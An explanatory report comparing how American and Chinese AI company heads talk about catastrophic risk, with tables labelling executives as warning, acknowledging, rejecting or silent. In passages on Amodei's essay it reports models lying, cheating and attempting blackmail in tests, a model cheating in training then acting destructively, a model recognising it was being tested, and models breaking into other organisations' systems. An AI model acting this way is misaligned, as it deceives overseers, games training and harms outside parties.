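# Whether American or Chinese AI leaders are the outliers on catastrophic risk

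## The question and the terms of the comparison

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Scientists, governments and some people who sell the technology discuss it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, has given odds of 10 to 25 per cent that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, two American rivals of Anthropic, have used similarly strong language. The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation in a public post. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described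 a panic among people who had not known that AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction.

Heads of Chinese AI companies seldom talk this way. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) notes that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, rarely grants interviews. According to the DeepSeek entry in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by outside experts, the company and its leadership do not discuss extreme risks.

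One explanation of the difference comes from Wang, a human rights researcher, who attributes the quiet of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent": the state decides what AI is for, and founders have seen what happens to business people who seem too independent. This explanation assumes that a company head who knows the technology and is free to speak will say something about catastrophe. If so, Amodei is behaving normally and Liang's reticence needs a special cause, such as political constraint.

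The rival explanation starts from the fact that company heads do not usually say their products might kill everyone. Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024, compiles remarks by the heads of the largest technology firms. Musk was the only sitting one who said outright that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon played the idea down. If that is how company heads behave, Liang resembles most of them and Amodei's behavior needs a special explanation. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive whom Axios quoted in *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), suggested fundraising, self-justification and a little ego as motives, while Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives may simply mean it. The European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch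 called existential risk an industry strategy in the title of *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*.

Corporate documents give this rival explanation some support. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. They estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 70) acknowledge no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment is the usual route to loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. So it is ordinary for a listed company to say nothing about the gravest risks.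 But the sample excluded several of the most capable developers because they had no publicly traded shares, and the heads of those firms do most of the warning.

### Unusual compared with whom

An outlier lies far from the rest of a set. Whether American or Chinese AI leaders are the outliers therefore depends on the set, here called the comparison group.

One possible comparison group is all heads of companies that build AI models or sell the means to build them, including chipmakers and cloud firms. Most of the executives in Lovely's compilation belong to this group, and most of them dismiss the risk or don't mention it. In this group, Amodei is the unusual one, rather than a Chinese founder who says little about the risk.

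If the group is limited to the heads of frontier labs, companies whose models are among the most capable in the world at the time, the answer reverses. By late 2024 executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all on record that AI could lead to human extinction, and Musk had been saying so for a decade. Among them, a frontier head who says nothing is the outlier. But if the bar for "frontier" is high enough, only American-owned labs clear it, and the group contains no Chinese head to judge. Membership also changes quickly. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its 2026 index partly from a leaderboard of 11 April, on which DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition anyway, and DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the cut-off.

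Another possible comparison group is the heads of firms that are trying to catch up, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. This group helps separate the effect of nationality from that of market position. A firm that is behind has a commercial reason to distrust talk of catastrophe, since such talk may lead to rules that its larger competitors can afford and it cannot. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, believes some large companies exaggerate existential risk to obtain regulation that locks smaller rivals out. If French and Chinese challengers behave alike, there is less reason to attribute the Chinese firms' behavior to Chinese politics.

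The right comparison group depends on what one wants to know. Someone who asks whether politics silences Chinese executives should compare them with people in the same commercial position elsewhere. Someone who wants to hear from the best-informed people would go to the frontier labs. Calling someone an outlier describes their position in a group, not whether they are right. Even the executives who warn most say too little by the standard of David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who sat on the index's review panel. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, he welcomed chief executives' recent gestures towards a pause but complained that they are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

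### Who counts, and under which label

A company head is a founder, chief executive or chair of a firm that builds AI models or sells the means to build them. Scientists, officials and other staff are not included, however prominent. This excludes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher who spoke about AI's dangers to society at a state-backed conference. The definition is strict because Chinese academics have written quite openly about catastrophe, and counting them with founders would hide the disputed difference between American and Chinese company heads. Bill Gates also signed the 2023 statement. He founded Microsoft but has held no formal role there since 2020, so his signature is weak evidence of how sitting heads behave.

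Some heads are harder to classify by nationality. Demis Hassabis is British and runs Google DeepMind from London, but Google owns the lab. This report counts him with the American heads because ownership largely decides which investors and lawyers a lab's head must answer to. Counting him as European would add a prominent warner to that group, so any claim that European heads do not warn depends on how he is classified.

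Four labels describe what company heads have said about catastrophic risk. Those who raise it unprompted *warn*, as Amodei did in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 per cent. Those who grant it when asked, or in writing, *acknowledge* it. When a CBS interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about AI's downsides in 2023, he said that at some point humanity loses control of the technology. Those who deny or belittle the risk *reject* it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told a *New Yorker* writer that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Those who have made no public statement are *silent*. Lovely, in Obsolete, found no statement on the risk from C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

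Job losses, bias, fraud and dependence on foreign suppliers do not count as catastrophic risk here, and excluding them affects how leaders are classified. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* specifies one downside, change in the labour market. That essay alone would classify him as silent on catastrophic risk, but his earlier statements make him a warner, so each label needs a date.

A simple count of who warns would group leaders who stay silent with those who reject the risk, which would spoil the comparison. A leader who rejects the risk has taken a public position, which is at least some evidence of belief. A silent leader may agree with Amodei, think him absurd, never have considered the matter, or be under orders. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. An instruction like that could explain silence, but it could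 hardly explain why Mensch has mocked the pursuit of human-level AI as a "pseudo-religious endeavor".

Opportunity also matters, because someone who almost never gives interviews has little chance to be asked about the risk and acknowledge it. Tim Cook of Apple was asked about it on *Good Morning America* in 2023, and he called for regulation without mentioning extinction. Cook and Liang both count as silent under this definition, but Cook's silence is more informative because he passed up a chance that Liang may never have had.

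This report counts corporate documents and leaders' personal statements separately because they often differ. xAI's corporate communications do not discuss extreme risk, while Musk told jurors in his 2026 court case against Altman that AI "could kill us all". Corporate communications at the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also omit the subject. Yet its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only industry representative among the Chinese signatories of a statement on AI red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). Meta's published safety framework, by contrast, covers catastrophic risk in growing detail, while Zuckerberg in 2024 described deception by AI as a longer-term theoretical risk.

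Law also affects documents more than interviews. Companies with American stock listings must file an annual report, the 10-K, in which many now describe their exposure to AI risks, so a cross-country count of documents partly reflects differences in securities rules. Saeri and colleagues add that a company may manage a risk it never discloses, or disclose one for show.

### Earlier comparisons

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in the two countries. For China, they searched in simplified characters, starting with 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") and adding terms they found, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). They prioritized government officials and academics at institutions that advise the government. For the United States, they focused on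 policymakers and testimony to government bodies. Their Chinese material includes a paper by Peking University scientists on the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a national standards committee's instruction to treat with caution any model that can deceive people or replicate itself. This suggests that scholars and officials, at least, could publish on the subject in China.

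None of this shows what share of leaders acknowledge extreme risk. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledge it and set aside the debate over whether it is plausible, so their collection leaves out anyone who rejected the idea or never mentioned it. They call their method subjective and do not claim that the collection is complete. Amodei, testifying to a Senate committee in 2023, is the only sitting company head among the Americans they quote, and they quote no head of a Chinese company.

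The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer because it covers what leaders say. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. One of the 37 indicators, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers whether leaders publicly recognise the potential for catastrophic harm and raise it with outside audiences, and how often, specifically and prominently they do so. This indicator has no grade of its own because the reviewers graded six broad domains. It shares the domain of information sharing and public messaging with nine others.

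| Company | Owner's country | Information sharing | Overall | Findings on what its leaders say about extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | B+ | C+ | Amodei warns, more sharply in 2026 than before |
| OpenAI | United States | B- | C | Altman sometimes raises it; his tone has grown more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | United States | B- | C | Hassabis discusses it regularly; Google's own leaders do not |
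| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | Historically muted; more emphasis since a 2025 change of leadership |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | Zhang signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D | D- | Leaders rarely engage with the subject |
| xAI | United States | D | F | Musk warns; the company does not |
| DeepSeek | China | D- | F | Liang rarely speaks in public |
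| Mistral | France | D- | F | Mensch dismisses it |

American firms' grades for information sharing range from B+ to D, the Chinese firms received D or D-, and the one European firm received D-. These grades are too blunt to establish a national gap. xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all received a D, although xAI's head warns of catastrophic risk, Z.ai's head signed a call for prohibition, and Alibaba Cloud's leaders hardly discuss the subject. DeepSeek and Mistral both received a D-, although Liang is silent on the risk and Mensch rejects it. The domain also covers matters that have little to do with leaders' speech, such as whether a firm publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it reported to a G7 transparency scheme, though the index notes that the Chinese firms are not based in G7 countries.

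The written findings are more useful than the letter grades. They show that leaders differ within the United States, with Meta's much quieter than Anthropic's, and they describe Mistral, in a country with a free press, as the most dismissive of the nine. But the organisation behind the index exists to reduce large-scale risks and treats a leader's willingness to discuss them as a sign of precaution, so leaders who say little lose marks whatever their reason. The index includes no company from Japan, South Korea or India, and its evidence ends three months before Amodei's September 2026 essay urging leading labs to improve their models more slowly.

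## American executives who warn and American executives who do not

Four heads of American-owned AI labs have raised catastrophic risk in public for years: Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their tone has varied considerably from year to year, Altman's most of all.

### What the four have said

Musk was the first of them to reach a wide audience. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. In September 2023 he told US senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists both remarks, along with his 2024 estimate, at a Saudi summit, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad". In September 2026, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still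 gave his estimate as around 20 per cent.

Musk's attitude toward the risk has changed more than his estimate of it. In 2014 he wanted regulators to step in. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well and that if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", a remark reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That November he predicted that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans". He sounds more resigned than alarmed, but he still counts as an executive who warns because he raises the subject himself.

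Altman has moved back and forth on catastrophic risk. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In early 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged the Senate to license AI developers. That November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* he predicted a transition that would feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI was gloomier than Altman at this stage, writing in November 2025 that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic".

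Altman then returned to warning about the risk. In early September 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many respects and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Within two weeks he had backed the slowdown call, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). His 2025 statements alone suggest someone who acknowledges the risk if pressed, but his record over eleven years is one of warnings interrupted by a long optimistic period.

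Amodei's worries are on record from 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), points to a 62-page transcript from that October, in which Amodei debates strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In July 2023, as head of Anthropic, Amodei warned senators that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two to three years. He too was more optimistic for a time, and his long essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was about how good the future could be. But in early 2025 he described the misuse and autonomy of AI as possible "threats to the lives of millions of people", and that September he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

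Hassabis is the most measured of the four. In October 2023 he compared AI with climate change, where governments had taken too long to coordinate, and said, "We can't afford the same delay with AI." In 2025 he likened AI to nuclear energy, useful but potentially "terribly destructive", and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". He also said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, was a "handful of years away".

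In July 2026 Hassabis went further and proposed a new regulator. TechNews' *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026) reported that he wants an American-led standards body to test the most capable models for threats to national security, and international authorities to act at once. Hindustan Times' *Future is not yet written* (2026) attributed this to his worry that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and TechRadar quoted him on a "precious window before AGI arrives". None of these statements includes a probability.

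The probabilities Musk and Amodei give are hard to compare. Amodei gave his 25 per cent when asked about p(doom), industry shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He said he hated the term and answered about things going very badly, which might include outcomes well short of extinction. Musk's figure is for AI that "goes bad", which is vaguer still. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own range is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are good evidence that two company heads take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

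### How the labs began

The labs these men run grew out of a small circle of people who thought about superintelligence before the subject was respectable. Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that he ranked AI as the century's top risk, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Musk was an early investor. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

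Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and made it a non-profit, in part because they did not want Google alone to control the technology. Amodei joined soon afterwards and worked on safety. In a 2017 podcast he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei then led a pro-safety faction that usually lost to Brockman's.

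Amodei left to co-found Anthropic after clashing with Altman over OpenAI's direction and the guardrails on its technology, according to The Irish Times (2026). Six colleagues went with him. Musk, who had already fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

The four executives' warnings are not independent of one another. Two of the men founded OpenAI together, a third worked there, and one of the founders had invested in the fourth man's company. This shared history also makes it less odd that they build what they warn about. Someone who believed in 2010 or 2015 that machines might soon outthink people had reason both to start a lab and to fear it, while most of the technology industry thought the idea fanciful and saw no reason to do either.

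### The argument of Amodei's January 2026 essay

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, is the fullest case for worry made by any company head. In it, he defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. The system's owner could run millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it may be one to two years away, but says it could take considerably longer.

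He gives two reasons for the short estimate. AI systems have improved predictably for about a decade as developers added computing power and training tasks, and AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation.

He then asks what a national security adviser should think if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027, able to take ten actions for every one of ours. He lists five worries. The country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use its inhabitants as mercenaries. A dictator or a rogue company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in ways nobody foresees. Only the first three worries concern catastrophic risk.

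On loss of control, the risk that AI develops hostile aims, Amodei argues that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", because models behave strangely for many reasons and some of that behavior will be persistent and destructive. He rejects the view that AI will do only what its makers trained it to do, since models have already lied, cheated and attempted blackmail in tests. He also rejects the older, stronger argument that any capable system will inevitably seek power because power helps with any goal. He thinks this argument is plausible but unproven, and that models pick up a mix of human-like characters from training instead of one fixed goal.

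Critics have said that the experiments behind this are artificial because researchers build situations that invite bad behavior. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar unnoticed traps, and he cites a case from Anthropic's real training environments in which trainers told a model not to cheat but cheating was possible. The model cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Amodei also doubts that testing before release would catch the problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested.

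His case gained some support in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off certain guardrails, as ABC7 reported, so the incidents show poor control more clearly than hostile intent.

His argument about terrorism is that AI could give more people the ability to kill on a large scale. Today the people with the skill to make a biological weapon are mostly highly educated and have careers to lose, while those who want to make one mostly lack the skill. An AI that can walk an average person through the process would let people do it without already having that skill. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The objection he takes most seriously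 is that disturbed people may not have the patience for months of laboratory work, even with an AI tutor, but he thinks that is too weak a protection to rely on.

Much of Amodei's essay is about remedies: training models to have a stable character, looking inside them for hidden aims, laws that make labs disclose their safety practices, and controls on selling advanced chips to China. He also names AI companies as a danger, ranking them after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that lead in AI, and undemocratic states with large data centres. Kahn, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

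Amodei changed his mind about what was feasible much faster than about the danger. In January he thought that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for it was too simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies paused. He thought that at most a slight moderation was possible, with chip controls giving democracies a few years' lead that they could use to be more careful. By the end of July, RTHK (2026) reported, he had joined more than 1,000 technology workers in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Six weeks later he called for a slowdown himself.

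Amodei acknowledges that the conclusion depends on the forecast of how fast AI will advance. If powerful AI is decades away, most of the urgency disappears. The argument that AI could be misaligned is harder to refute because it only requires a probability above zero, which almost nobody would dispute. But a reader can accept every step and still not know whether the chance is 1 per cent or 25.

### Executives who reject the risk or leave it alone

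Jensen Huang of Nvidia puts the risk at zero, at least for the near future. Yet in the 2023 *New Yorker* profile in which he compared AI with a microwave oven, he acknowledged that autonomous "doomsday AIs" were a concern and said that "No AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop."

By 2025 Huang and Amodei were quarrelling in public. They disagreed over whether Amodei thought only Anthropic could build AI safely, and Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that he had never claimed this. Nvidia also had a financial interest in the quarrel, because it sells advanced chips and Anthropic supports controls on exporting them. In 2026 Huang said that chief executives who predict sweeping job losses have a "God complex".

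Huang made his strongest statement on catastrophe in a CBS interview in September 2026, a week after the slowdown call. He said "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and put the chance of the world ending then at "0%". *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also called the warnings "irresponsible" and ungrounded in science. He accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, but he regards safety as mainly an engineering matter that companies should spend more on, and he thinks existing law is enough to hold them to account. He said the industry "should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

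Huang's estimate of zero covers only the period up to 2030. Most of those who worry would agree that the world will probably still be here then, and he did not say what he thinks of 2040. He still rejects the warnings as baseless and questions the good faith of the people who issue them. This doesn't make him wrong, but a slowdown would directly reduce Nvidia's sales, so he has at least as much at stake as the men he accuses.

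Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, a smaller American chipmaker whose customers include OpenAI, took a milder line in October 2026. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference, he complained that fear was overshadowing the benefits of AI, such as better cancer treatment, and suggested that some industry leaders should watch how they talk. *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he wants reasonable regulation and accepts that powerful technology always raises the question of what happens "in the hands of bad people". He plays down the prospect of extinction but accepts the risk of ordinary misuse, so the label "rejects" fits him loosely.

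Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected the idea that AI poses a catastrophic risk for a decade, though his older remarks are blunter than his recent ones. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical".

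In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said only that nothing the field would build in the next year came near posing a catastrophic risk. He was more worried about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", and said that concern about bioweapons made sense to him. In a July 2025 memo on Meta's pursuit of superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns". He has moved from ridiculing the risks towards partly acknowledging them, but has never raised them as a warning.

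The evidence on Satya Nadella of Microsoft is old, dating from June 2023, when he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" and compared AI's promise with the industrial revolution. Microsoft was then the largest investor in OpenAI, so he almost certainly knew Altman's views. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, praised the benefits of generative AI in his April 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction, although Amazon had by then invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

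Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, falls between the two groups. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Later that year, on a podcast, he said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

### The charge of "doom marketing"

Critics have long said that Amodei exaggerates the danger to sell his products. When CBS News put this to him, he answered that some of Anthropic's claims "just can be verified now", that others would depend on the future, and that he was giving his best judgment. In 2026 critics called his warnings "doom marketing". He replied in a Bloomberg interview that June, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). "No doom is coming," he said, "but this is something we should see coming." He added that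 he always discusses ways to deal with the risks, and he blamed social media for cutting his interviews down to clips of a few seconds.

Amodei's answer to the charge is incomplete because the interview was mostly about jobs. He was defending his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level office work, and he said little about why a company might gain from talk of extinction. Huang's version of the charge, three months later, was about extinction. He said he did not know the warners' motives, then hinted at one by saying, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have."

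Alexander, a blogger who has long taken the risk seriously, separates the accusation into three versions, in which the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism, or seeking rules that only large firms can meet. In reply, he cites the 2013 transcript and a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more.

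This shows that the companies did not invent the fear. Altman's record suggests that commercial interest might still affect how loudly a chief executive voices a fear he already had, but it seems to make him quieter, not louder as the critics claim. He was gloomiest before OpenAI had anything to sell and most cheerful while it was growing fastest. Microsoft and Amazon had large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and would have profited from any publicity, but their chief executives did not use talk of catastrophe to advertise the two labs.

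Conduct is a better test than motive, but the evidence on conduct is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic deleted a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that a pause by one company would leave the field to less careful rivals. But that August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, which must have been expensive. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its summer 2026 index that at xAI, among others, leaders' public commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The four men's statements therefore show what they are willing to say, which is the subject here, but are much weaker evidence of how they run their companies.

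### How many warn

The table gives ten heads of American companies and the most recent evidence for each label.

| Head | Company | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Warns | Essay of January 2026; slowdown call, September 2026 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Warns | "Unknown waters", September 2026; optimistic in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Warns | About 20 per cent, still quoted in September 2026 |
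| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Warns | Call for urgent action, July 2026 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Acknowledges | Underlying risk "pretty high", 2025 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Rejects, but softening | "Hysterical", 2016; "novel safety concerns", 2025 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Rejects | "Not at all worried", 2023; may be out of date |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Rejects | "0%" for 2030, September 2026 |
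| Andrew Feldman | Cerebras | Rejects | Complaint about doomsday talk, October 2026 |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon | Silent | Letter to shareholders, April 2024 |

Four of the ten executives warn. That share is probably too high for American company heads in general, because the list includes the best-known warners and omits dozens of firms whose heads have said nothing memorable on the subject. Adding Apple's Tim Cook, who is silent, and Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, who called the fear overhyped in 2018, lowers the share to a third. Counting Hassabis as British also lowers it to a third, even without adding Cook and Bezos.

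The four executives who warn of catastrophe all run labs from the same small circle, and none of the other six warns. If being American were enough to make a company head speak out, some of those six should do so too, since they work under the same laws and face the same press. Several also own part of the labs whose heads warn. Executives differ even within one corporation. Hassabis raises the danger himself, while Pichai, whose company owns DeepMind, mostly acknowledges it when an interviewer asks.

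The four labs share two features that might explain why their leaders warn: they build some of the most capable models, and their founders were already worried about AI. It is hard to tell which feature matters because the two nearly always occur together in the American cases. Meta is the main exception. It has spent enormous sums on large models, but its founder came to AI from social media and doesn't warn. This suggests that founders' prior beliefs matter more than technical position, but Meta is only one company, and its models have often trailed the leaders. We also can't tell from the American record whether a founder with Amodei's beliefs would speak as freely in a country where the government disapproved.

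## What Chinese AI executives say and what limits them

At least one Chinese founder shares Amodei's belief about where AI is heading. Liang Wenfeng, who financed DeepSeek from his own hedge fund, thinks machines will reach general intelligence and has organised his company around that goal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, that Liang's outlook seems quite similar to Altman's. Unlike Altman, though, Liang has not warned about the dangers of such machines.

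### Liang Wenfeng in public and in private

Liang says little in public on any subject. By January 2025 he had given two media interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In February 2025 he met President Xi Jinping at a televised gathering of entrepreneurs. He and his company then skipped the major Chinese technology conferences for months, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). His public silence on extinction therefore proves little by itself.

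Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked online in July 2026, and the newsletter ChinaTalk analysed them in *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang described AGI as the company's "main quest". He thinks the missing piece is models that keep acquiring knowledge by themselves, whereas developers now feed them large amounts of prepared data. He admitted that his team does not know how to build such models. He also expects AI research to become "self-iterating", after which AI systems would work out how to give robots general intelligence.

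In four hours nobody mentioned the dangers of AGI. The investors' most frequent worry was whether DeepSeek could train its models on Chinese chips.

Liang's silence about AI's dangers in that meeting is better evidence than his silence in public, because he was speaking freely. He told the investors that DeepSeek could get hold of "some noncompliant chips", that he expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, and that the government would not give the company any money if it failed. A founder willing to say these things in private could also have said that AGI frightened him. Still, minutes contain only what a note-taker chose to keep, and someone asking for money has little reason to dwell on how his product might go wrong. ChinaTalk suggests that a company that is behind has an interest in hoping the race is far from over, and that Liang may also just be less worried.

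DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after posts about Liang's leaked remarks on Nvidia chips and China's AI gap went viral, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*. ChinaTalk adds that Liang was reportedly furious and also postponed plans to list the company on a stock exchange. He is unlikely to talk more after this.

ChinaTalk compares Liang with Hassabis. Both men built labs to pursue general intelligence and cared more about research than about business or products. Hassabis warned about general intelligence for years, and he resigned from Google on 5 August 2026, a few weeks after calling for a new regulator. Liang counts as silent, and the minutes make it somewhat more likely that he has no warning to give.

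### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek's best-known remarks about danger came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher who spoke on a panel at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. Five other companies sent their chief executives to the same panel.

Chen said that AI would be a great help to people in the short term, could threaten jobs within five to ten years, and might take over the rest of human work within 10 to 20. Technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender", he said. He was very positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society.

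Press reports described this as pessimism about AI's impact on humanity, which makes it sound closer to Amodei's warnings than it was. Chen spoke only of job loss, not of catastrophic risks such as AI killing people or escaping control. He also does not head a company, so his remarks do not change DeepSeek's place in the comparison.

His appearance was more unusual for DeepSeek than for China. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, a Bloomberg column, thought the speaker had come close to a subject that Beijing had spent years trying to bury, but he was speaking on a government stage. Even Yaqiu Wang, the strongest advocate of the view that politics explains Chinese quietness, notes that worries about job losses and scams appear in Chinese public debate, especially when people present them as part of responsible governance.

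Another DeepSeek developer went further in September 2026, writing on WeChat that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to 박 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*.

### Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also used to speak rarely in public. His appearance at Alibaba's 2024 cloud conference was his first since he took over the cloud business, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

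On 24 September 2025 he gave a keynote about superintelligence at that conference. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. Afra writes that the heads of big Chinese firms had until then preferred phrases such as "inclusive AI" and seldom talked about machines surpassing people.

In the full transcript, in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu describes three stages of AI. In the first, AI learned from the written record of human knowledge. In the second, which he thought had already begun, it uses tools and acts in the world on goals that people set. In the third, it surpasses humans. To reach that stage, AI must get raw data directly from the physical world, instead of relying mostly on human summaries as it does now, and must learn to improve itself by building its own training infrastructure and upgrading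 its own design. In Wu's account, general intelligence would free people from 80 per cent of routine work, and superintelligence would tackle disease, clean energy and interstellar travel.

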